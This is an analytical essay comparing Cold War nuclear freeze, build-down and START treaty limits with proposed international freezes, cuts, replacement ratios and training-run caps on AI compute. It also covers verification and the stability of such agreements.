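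The terms that officials were willing to accept are better evidence about the rule. They told Reagan that various build-down ratios for bombers would not interfere with American plans, as long as retired B-52s counted and the final limit stayed at 350 or 400. They rejected a build-down of bomber weapons, which would have interfered. In this case the need to protect the program shaped the rule, which supports the freeze supporters' complaint that the United States could reduce on paper while building almost everything it wanted.

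The Senate never settled the question. On 31 October, Kennedy and Hatfield offered their freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the limit on government debt, a few hours before the old limit expired. Cohen managed the opponents' time in the debate. After the Senate set the freeze aside, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported that the Senate had also signaled support for the build-down. The vote was 84 to 13, but it was weak evidence of support because senators knew the sponsors would withdraw the proposal. They could express interest in reductions without deciding on a ratio or on which new weapons to allow. Kennedy tried again in October 1984 and lost 55 to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*.

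The freeze resolution that the House passed in May 1983 also left room for new weapons. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it allowed the United States to continue modernizing until both countries had ratified an agreement. It also asked congressional committees to study a mutual build-down. A member could therefore vote for the freeze in principle and still vote to fund the MX without contradicting the text of either measure.

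## What the later reductions show

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze or a build-down. START I, which they signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, set equal ceilings that fell in three steps over seven years. It had the kind of ceilings Reagan had proposed in 1982 and a fixed timetable like the one in his 1983 offer, but no replacement ratio.

### The limits in START I

The table compares the final ceilings in the *START I Treaty* with Reagan's original plan.

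| Measure | Reagan's plan, 1982 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile warheads | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| ICBM warheads | 2,500 | no overall limit, but 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones |
| Missiles and bombers | 850 missiles, with bombers separate | 1,600 in all |
| Heavy ICBMs | 110, and later none | 154 |
| Missile throw-weight | about 1.8 million kg | 3.6 million kg |
| Missile and bomber warheads combined | no limit | 6,000 |

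The ceiling on missile warheads agreed after nine years was within 100 of the number Reagan first proposed. The United States conceded much of the rest. The throw-weight ceiling was twice as high as Reagan had proposed, the Soviet Union could keep half its heavy missiles, and a single limit covered missiles and bombers together, as in the Soviet offer of 1,800.

The cuts were still uneven, as the figures that the two governments exchanged for September 1990 make clear.

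| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | American cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accountable warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 43% | 42% |
| Ballistic missile warheads | 8,210 | 9,416 | 40% | 48% |
| Throw-weight | 2.4 million kg | 6.6 million kg | none | 46% |
| Heavy ICBMs | 0 | 308 | none | 50% |

Only the heavy missiles fell by exactly half, although politicians described these reductions as 50 percent cuts. PNND's *START I Treaty*, a summary by an international network of legislators, notes that Moscow promised in a side letter to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years.

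The reduction in actual weapons was smaller because of how the treaty counted bombers. An American bomber with cruise missiles usually counted as ten warheads but could carry 20, and a bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. If the United States used its full allowance of 4,900 missile warheads, the remaining 1,100 would cover 110 cruise-missile bombers, which could carry 2,200 weapons. The 1991 rules therefore left out some existing warheads, unlike the 1983 rules, which had included warheads that did not exist. According to *The Unfinished Work of Arms Control* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997), the treaty would reduce American strategic warheads from 13,000 to about 8,000 (38 percent) and Soviet ones from 11,000 to about 8,000 (27 percent).

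Each side could have no more than 8,050 missile warheads after three years, 6,750 after five and 4,900 after seven. The United States therefore had to remove only 160 in total over the first three years, but 925 a year in the last two. Reagan's 1983 offer would have required removing 440 every year. Like that offer, these ceilings applied whether or not a country modernized.

Article V of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) allows "modernization and replacement of strategic offensive arms" except where another provision forbids it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the main bans covered new types of heavy missile and missiles with more than ten warheads. Below the ceilings, a country could replace old weapons one for one. The treaty lists the MX and the Trident II as existing types. The Soviet Union was meanwhile deploying a more accurate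 SS-18 with more powerful warheads, and American analysts thought this would make up for much of the loss of 154 SS-18s. Freeze supporters had predicted this kind of result.

The treaty reflects, in a small way, Glenn Kent's idea that a missile should be counted by how much it can lift. For some new types, a country had to divide 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and the missile's warhead count had to be at least the next whole number below the result. A new single-warhead missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kg and a 150 kg warhead would have counted as at least two warheads, because 400 divided by 150 is about 2.7. This made it harder to build an oversized missile, declare one warhead and add others later.

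### From deadlock to agreement

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, now covering strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles and missile defense together. Negotiators met in Geneva that March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

In the autumn Gorbachev offered to halve the weapons that could reach the other country's territory and to limit each side to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 60 percent in any one category (land, sea or bombers). The offer counted American aircraft and missiles based near the Soviet Union but not comparable Soviet weapons aimed at Western Europe. Even so, it would have limited ICBM warheads to 3,600, far below the 6,800 that American officials had calculated from the Soviet position of 1983. The United States responded by proposing a limit of 3,000. In November, Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the principle of 50 percent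 reductions.

The main obstacle was now the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research program on defenses against ballistic missiles that Reagan had announced in March 1983. Gorbachev made the cuts conditional on a ban on weapons in space. His concern had some logic, because deep cuts would have made a defense more valuable. A defense that can stop 1,000 warheads matters little against 8,000, but it could stop all of the few hundred that might survive a first strike. Reagan argued that SDI would protect both countries and offered to share it.

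At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. They also discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, but the meeting collapsed when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the dispute. At a summit that December, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating those missiles and settled the START limits of 4,900 missile warheads and 154 heavy missiles. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped requiring an agreement on missile defense before it would sign START, but it reserved the right to withdraw from START if the United States broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

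### Why Moscow changed its position

Reagan's supporters credit the reductions to his refusal to stop building, arguing that Moscow gave up its best missiles because it faced the MX, the Trident II and SDI. Gorbachev's 1985 offer supports this view, since he made it conditional on limits on SDI. But the Soviet leaders of 1983 faced the same American programs and let the talks lapse. Congress then eased the pressure somewhat by limiting the MX to 50 missiles in silos and giving SDI less money than Reagan requested. Many of the largest Soviet concessions came in those later years, and Moscow dropped its condition on missile defense without getting any new limit on SDI.

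The change of leader fits the timing better. Gorbachev inherited a slow economy with a heavy military burden and came to believe that extra warheads added little to Soviet security. His scientific advisers told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat a missile defense, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly in February 1987 against making reductions wait for an agreement on SDI. This explanation is compatible with the first, since Gorbachev wanted to stop competing with American programs partly because of the cost.

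Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the freeze campaign, argues that antinuclear movements influenced both governments. The evidence is good for Washington, where Reagan's officials wrote that they needed a build-down to win votes in Congress. The influence on Moscow is harder to measure, but the Princeton physicist von Hippel worked directly with one of Gorbachev's advisers on ways to monitor a nuclear test ban.

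The treaty alone does not prove that refusing a freeze caused the cuts, because we cannot know what would have happened if the two countries had stopped building in 1983. Gorbachev, who took office two years later, might have offered the same reductions from lower levels, or felt less need to offer any. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests for about a year and a half from August 1985 while proposing deep cuts, although critics had said that a halt would leave Moscow with no incentive to reduce.

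Both arsenals also grew during the interval. If the totals of 13,000 and 11,000 are comparable with Norris and colleagues' counts for the end of 1983, about 44 percent of the American cut and 60 percent of the Soviet cut under START I only reversed growth since then. The breakup of the Soviet Union delayed the start of the treaty until December 1994, so the treaty's final ceilings did not apply until December 2001.

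### The single-warhead missile after 1983

The Soviet Union carried out part of the Scowcroft Commission's plan before the United States did. In 1985 it began deploying the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile with a single warhead, though it also built the ten-warhead SS-24. START I addressed the problem of counting mobile missiles by tying them to known places. It limited each restricted area to five square kilometers and ten road-mobile launchers, let the launchers leave only for specified purposes, and required every mobile missile to have a unique identifier.

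The American small missile flew successfully in April 1991, but by then the threat that had justified its cost was fading. President George H. W. Bush canceled its mobile launcher that September and the missile itself in January 1992.

A year later Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II. It would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including every remaining SS-18 and MX. Kissinger had proposed this change in 1983, except that START II let submarine missiles keep several warheads each, up to a total of 1,750.

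Many members of the Russian parliament objected that, because of the exception, the reduction would lock in an American advantage. The ceilings were equal, but Russia would have to scrap the core of its force and then build hundreds of single-warhead missiles to reach them, when it could afford about ten a year. The United States could easily reach them by keeping its submarines and putting warheads back on missiles from which it had removed them.

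The U.S. Senate approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000, on condition that the Senate also approve later agreements extending the treaty's deadline and clarifying the 1972 treaty's limits on missile defense. The Senate never voted on those agreements. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia responded the next day by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II. Missile defense had also delayed the first START treaty.

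The United States went ahead without the treaty, retiring the last MX in 2005 and reducing every Minuteman III to one warhead by 2014. Russia kept its MIRVed missiles and built new ones. The American change is also reversible. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider 2026) cites an estimate that the 400 or so warheads on Minuteman missiles could increase to about 1,000.

### New START and the offer to keep its limits

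New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The warhead limit was 74 percent below START I's 6,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, though each bomber counted as only one warhead. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023.

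On 22 September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang 2025) reported no formal American reply. President Donald Trump at first called the proposal a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, hours after the treaty ended, he wrote that it was "badly negotiated" and that experts should work on a new one (DW 2026). *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (PBS 2026) noted that the two largest arsenals were without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

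The United States and Russia could still observe New START's limits informally after the treaty expired. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that American and Russian representatives had discussed a six-month understanding. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did.

The two governments did not begin negotiations. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday," according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Three weeks later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no basis for resuming them, RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported. On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced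 no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The lock-in charge in 2026

American opponents of Putin's offer objected to it much as Reagan had objected to the freeze. In *Time to End New START*, Anderson and Trachtenberg (2025) wrote that the limits would "lock the United States into strict numerical force levels" while China built without restriction. They added that Putin had declared Russian modernization 95 percent complete while the American program was long delayed. The Atlantic Council (2026) likewise argued that an extension made no sense when the United States might soon face two nuclear peers and could not verify Russian compliance.

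DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, made the official American case in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty had placed "unilateral constraints" on the United States. Its limits covered almost all deployed American weapons, he said, while Russia had thousands of shorter-range weapons outside them and China had no limits.

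The charge is weak for two of these three gaps. New START did not restrict shorter-range weapons, so the United States could have built more of them. The treaty also did not stop the country from replacing old missiles, and DiNanno himself said it would complete modernization programs begun under the treaty. A hold at 1,550 would have been much looser than Forsberg's freeze.

The argument about China is stronger. DiNanno expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Schneider thought it might be adding 200 a year. A hold would have prevented the United States from uploading, or putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. Dodge and Payne (2025), in *Putin's New START Offer*, considered uploading the cheapest way for the United States to respond soon. But the strength of the argument depends on how long the hold lasts. At Schneider's rate, China would have added about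 200 warheads during the one year that Putin offered. Schneider also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that uploading to 3,500 warheads would cost only $100 million, which he says would be spent over several years. A one-year delay would have made little difference unless it led to repeated extensions.

Between the United States and Russia alone, it is less clear which side a hold would have favored. Schneider quotes a Federation of American Scientists estimate that, without limits, the United States could deploy 3,570 strategic warheads and Russia 2,475. On those figures, the limits kept the United States from taking a lead. Schneider thinks the Russian number could be as much as 2,000 too low, in which case U.S. uploading would only close a gap. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead if both countries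 began uploading. Her warning is compatible with the federation's estimate, because Russia could upload faster at first and still have less room to expand.

Dodge and Payne also argued that the United States would obey the limits and Russia almost certainly would not. This objection concerns the lack of verification, so it would apply equally to an unverified reduction. It was harder to answer than the point about numbers because the United States had conducted no inspections in Russia since March 2020.

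Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that making Chinese participation a precondition could leave no limits at all. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, refused to join talks on the day DiNanno spoke, saying the two largest nuclear powers had to cut first. He nonetheless urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer, which would not have limited China.

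In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called on China, Russia, the United States, France and Britain to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing long-range weapons while Washington and Moscow negotiated a successor to New START. Including China would answer the American complaint that a bilateral limit leaves China free to build. It would also give China the strongest grounds of the three largest powers to object that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage, because it would be halting with a much smaller arsenal than the other two, as the Soviet Union would have done had it accepted the American proposal of 1964.

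## Freezes, cuts and replacement ratios for AI compute

China could also object that limits on artificial intelligence would lock in its disadvantage, because it has far less compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, than the United States. Most compute comes from expensive, specialized chips in large data centers, which are easier to find and count than software. Researchers who fear that AI could become too capable to control have therefore proposed limits on compute, much as the treaties of the 1970s limited launchers because satellites could see them.

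### Stocks, flows and training runs

A limit could apply to a country's stock of AI chips, to the flow of new chips it gets each year, or to the compute used in a single training run, the process that produces an AI model. Analysts often measure stocks and flows in H100-equivalents, after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. They measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

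Under a freeze on chip stocks alone, a developer could still train a larger model by running the same chips for longer. A cap on training runs alone would let a country keep buying chips and use them all for one huge run on the day it leaves the agreement. Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal avoided such gaps by covering testing, production and deployment.

### What the current proposals would limit

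The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Other runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from both countries' inspectors. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility.

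The draft would require developers of the largest models, Chinese as well as American, to train with less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. Neither country would have to give up chips, and companies could keep running existing models for their customers (inference).

The draft sets no schedule for lowering its limits. A technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The two governments could also limit yearly chip production to replacements for aging chips plus "modest expansion." This optional limit is close to a one-for-one replacement rule.

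AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a different course called Plan A. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, stop developing more capable AI in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Plan A limits what developers do with compute more than how much they have. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls growth in compute good while the two countries cooperate, provided they prepare ways to disarm if the deal fails.

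Plan A could also lead to a limit on the production of ordinary computer chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if consumer hardware production were on track to roughly double from its current level, governments might introduce tradable production permits or require designs that cannot train AI.

The closest a government has come to adopting a national compute cap was a one-sided US rule. Issued in January 2025, it capped the computing power many countries could import and almost completely barred imports by countries under arms embargoes (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). American allies were among its critics. In May the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply.

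None of these proposals contains a replacement ratio like the one in the Cohen–Nunn build-down. The AI build-down in the example below is hypothetical and modeled on the nuclear one.

### What each country has and could lose

Estimates of the world's AI compute are rising quickly. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported the research group Epoch AI's estimate of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the total at around 20 million.

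Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. If the total was 15 million H100-equivalents, they owned between 10 and 11 million. China probably had about 2 million, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into the country through 2025 and describes this as roughly a third of its compute. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

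China is therefore behind in something that matters, but it is less clear that a freeze would keep it from catching up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of world compute at about 11 percent, measured by electric power, and assumes it will reach about 15 percent by 2031. A freeze would deny China that gain in share. But if there were no freeze, and world compute tripled from 20 million H100-equivalents while the American share stayed near 70 percent, the gap between the two countries would grow from about 12 million to 33 million. In absolute terms, a freeze on the stock would hold back the United States much more than China.

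Many American analysts worry more about giving up a lead than about being locked into a disadvantage. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" but argue that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

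Analysts at Fudan University describe the debate in Washington as being about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. They were writing about export controls, but China could make the same complaint about a treaty that fixed its stock at a fifth of the American one. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said Chinese policymakers were aiming to use AI throughout the economy rather than to build human-level general AI. If so, China might object less to a cap on very large training runs than to a limit on chips, which would also restrict everyday use.

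### An invented example

The table applies the earlier formulas to a leader with compute equal to 10 million H100s and a laggard with 2 million. These figures are invented but close to the estimates for the United States and China at the end of 2025. Stocks are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Gap | Leader's stock as a multiple of the laggard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
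| Freeze | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 20 percent cut | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Equal ceiling of 2 million | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 5 million, laggard builds up to it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2:1 replacement, both replace everything | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2:1 replacement, only the laggard replaces everything | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The laggard has little reason to prefer the percentage cut to a freeze, since it would have to scrap 400,000 H100-equivalents and would still have only a fifth of the leader's compute.

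The build-down is worse for the laggard than the freeze. In 1983 the two superpowers had similar numbers of warheads, and the United States could accept a smaller force in exchange for a newer one. In AI, the laggard is short of compute itself, and the 2:1 rule would halve its stock if it modernized. The rule would narrow the proportional gap only if it were stricter for the leader. If the leader had to retire two units for each new one and the laggard only one, the leader could end with 5 million units and the laggard with 2 million.

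The effect of an equal ceiling depends on its level. At 2 million, the leader gives up 80 percent of its compute and the laggard gives up nothing. At 5 million, the leader gives up half and the laggard may more than double its stock. If the laggard builds up to the ceiling, the combined total still falls from 12 million to 10 million, but a reduction agreement will have created a second large AI power. The START ceilings on total warheads did not raise this problem because both countries began above them.

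A cap on training runs is also an equal ceiling. Under the MIRI draft, neither country could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, however many chips it had. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run of that size takes 16 H100s about two years, so the laggard's 2 million chips would be far more than enough. The leader could still run five times as many copies of the permitted models.

### Why the ratio must count compute

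The original build-down let a country replace two small missiles with a much larger one. A ratio that counted chips would have the same defect, because new chips are usually faster than the ones they replace.

Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one. Under a 2:1 rule by number, a company retires 1,000 old chips and installs 500 new ones. The new chips do the work of 1,500 old ones, so the company's compute has risen by half. In general, if a new chip does p times the work of an old one and the ratio is r:1, replacing every old chip multiplies total compute by p/r, so compute falls only if p is smaller than r.

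If both countries in the example replaced all their chips this way, the leader would go from 10 million to 15 million H100-equivalents and the laggard from 2 million to 3 million. The number of chips would halve, but the gap in compute would grow from 8 million to 12 million.

Chip performance also differs between countries. The best Chinese AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Two 910Cs therefore provide about as much compute as 1.2 H100s. If a Chinese company replaced them with a single H100, it would have half as many chips but only about a sixth less compute.

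If the ratio were set in H100-equivalents, the company would have to retire old chips with a combined performance twice that of the new chip. The conversion is not exact, because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they move data. Scher and colleagues use H100-equivalents anyway, because they think these differences matter less than the number of operations a chip performs each second.

Counting compute also makes it easier to decide what is new, a question that troubled the officials who studied the nuclear build-down. A faster chip is a separate object that inspectors can record when it leaves the factory. But software can make an old chip more useful, just as better guidance could make an old missile more dangerous, and a hardware rule would not count that improvement.

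### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, which is known as algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 two years later.

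A fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models every year, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If the cap is C and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can do with C what would have taken C × gᵗ at the start. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would after one year permit a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3, which took three times as much compute to train. After three years, the cap would permit what had once required 27 times as much.

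To hold capability constant, a compute cap that starts at C has to fall to C/gᵗ after t years, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With threefold progress, the cap has to fall by two-thirds every year. START I, by comparison, reduced accountable warheads by about 42 percent over seven years.

The speed of progress is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how quickly the cap would have to fall at different rates of progress, and how long it would take to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft.

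| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Yearly cut in the cap | Time to reach 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 90% | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 98% | 1.1 years |

The maximum size of unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days. Barnett warns that if progress continued long enough, a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would no longer work.

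A schedule of automatic cuts, like the annual percentage in Reagan's 1983 offer, would prevent one government from blocking each reduction. But negotiators would have to choose the rate in advance. If they cut the limit threefold a year and progress turned out to be tenfold, the effective limit would more than triple every year, while a tenfold cut would ban harmless models as well if progress was only threefold.

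A compute limit might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains come from methods that help mainly at large scale, so those gains may have depended on growing compute budgets. If that is right, algorithmic progress would weaken a cap more slowly than past rates suggest. But scarcity gives developers a reason to economize. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded to American chip controls with more efficient models and software.

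The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or training more efficient, instead of relying on either effect. The ban would bring the agreement closer to Forsberg's freeze, which would have stopped both improvements and additions, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as hardware.

### How a pause can become less stable

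A pause in AI development can also weaken even if the gap between the two countries stays the same. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep acquiring chips. His numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is relevant to any agreement that lets chip stocks grow.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's methods. It has less to learn as it gets closer to the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. That gives the leader up to a year to discover the violation and respond. The follower has more compute later in the pause, so a secret program started after one year would take only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would take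 5.7 months.

The less time the two countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need. If m is the average number of detections per month and w is the response time in months, deterrence requires that m be at least ξ/w, where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's value of 0.383 for ξ, the minimum is 0.032 detections a month at the start. In the model, that rate is enough to deter cheating even though a cheater would have only a 32 percent chance of being caught in time.

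Gan assumes that neither country will pay for more than 0.056 detections a month. At that rate, deterrence fails once the response time is shorter than about 6.9 months, which happens almost 19 months into the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last about 11 months.

Limiting the flow of new chips would help, because the response time in this model shrinks only as compute grows. A freeze on both capability and compute would therefore be more stable than a pause in capability alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an optional limit on chip production for a similar reason, to prevent a country from building up enough capacity to race ahead after it withdraws.

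Equal compute, however, makes cheating harder to deter. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for. An agreement would again be possible if monitoring cost half as much. An equal ceiling addresses the follower's complaint about being kept behind, but it leaves the leader less time to react if the follower cheats.

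The people who proposed Plan A also take the danger of collapse seriously. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they gave the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that two countries can both fear uncontrolled AI without having a bargain that each would want to keep.

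### Where chips differ from warheads

#### Civilian use

Private companies own most AI chips and use many of them to serve customers, whereas governments own nuclear warheads and use them only for military purposes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and running its products for around a billion users.

A cut in the stock would therefore be costly and might not slow research. If OpenAI had lost half its chips, it could in principle have shut down its products and kept its research at full strength. Most companies would not do that willingly, but a government in a race might order it. A cap on training runs affects research more directly and lets customers keep using existing models.

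#### Wear and replacement

A bomber such as the B-52 can serve for decades, but AI chips usually last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. A country therefore cannot avoid a replacement ratio for long by keeping its old chips.

Suppose chips last four years and a country's stock is evenly spread by age, so that a quarter of the original stock wears out each year. Under a 2:1 rule measured in compute, the country replaces half of what it loses. After four years the leader in the example would have 5 million H100-equivalents and the laggard 1 million, and after eight years they would have 2.5 million and 500,000. The build-down would then work much like cutting both stocks by about 16 percent a year. Lehman's objection, that a side with modern weapons could build nothing, would be much weaker.

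A ban on new chips would be harsher still. If chips last four years, both stocks would fall to zero in four years. To freeze the stock, an agreement has to permit enough production to replace the chips that wear out.

#### Models that outlast the hardware

A country that destroys the chips it used to train an AI model still has the model, whereas destroying a missile eliminates the weapon itself. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because a government could never prove to its rival that it had kept no copy.

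The date of an agreement therefore matters more for AI than for warheads. If two countries had halved their arsenals in 1983, each would have had half as many warheads, regardless of when it had built them. But if two countries halve their chips after one of them has trained a dangerous model, that country still has the model and can run it on a small part of its remaining hardware.

#### Copying and distillation

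Models also spread in ways that warheads cannot. A developer can publish a model's files for anyone to download, or a thief can steal them. A competitor can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

The lagging country's ability to copy the leader's work weakens its objection that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, despite the large difference in compute. A country with a fifth of the chips is therefore not necessarily far behind in what its best models can do. But even with copying, it can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments.

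#### Controls that already bind one side

In 1983 neither superpower could prevent the other from building missiles, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It also bars Chinese firms from having their chips made in overseas factories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It loosened one restriction in January 2026, when it began to consider exports to China of chips up to the H200 class case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

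China could argue that a freeze would lock in a gap that American policy had widened. The United States could reply that a mutual freeze would also limit American companies, which the export controls do not do. Both arguments are reasonable, so the starting date of a freeze is a political choice.

Export controls could also keep the laggard from reaching an equal ceiling. If the limit were 5 million H100-equivalents, the laggard would have the right to add 3 million but might have no way to buy or make them. Russia faced a similar problem under START II because it could not afford to build up to the treaty's equal ceilings. To make the ceiling equal in practice, the leader would have to sell chips to its rival or let others do so.

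### What inspectors would have to check

Each rule would need a different kind of evidence.

| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, percentage cut or equal ceiling on the stock | How much compute each country has | Hidden and smuggled chips |
| Limit on new chips | What factories make and where the chips go | Production outside the main supply chain |
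| Cap on training runs | What the chips are doing | Telling training from other uses |
| 2:1 replacement | What each country destroyed and installed, in H100-equivalents | Resale or concealment of retired chips |

Large data centers are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their size, power use and purchases. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

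Smuggling is a serious problem for any limit on the stock. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The gap between those figures is more than three times the 400,000 that the laggard in the example would have to scrap under a 20 percent cut. Without a reliable starting count, inspectors could not tell whether the cut had taken place.

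Even a nearly complete count of chips might not be enough to enforce a strict cap on training. Plan A aims to track 98.5 percent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the untracked 1.5 percent would be 300,000. A country with all of them at one secret site could in principle reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. The same error would hardly matter in a comparison of national stocks.

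New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

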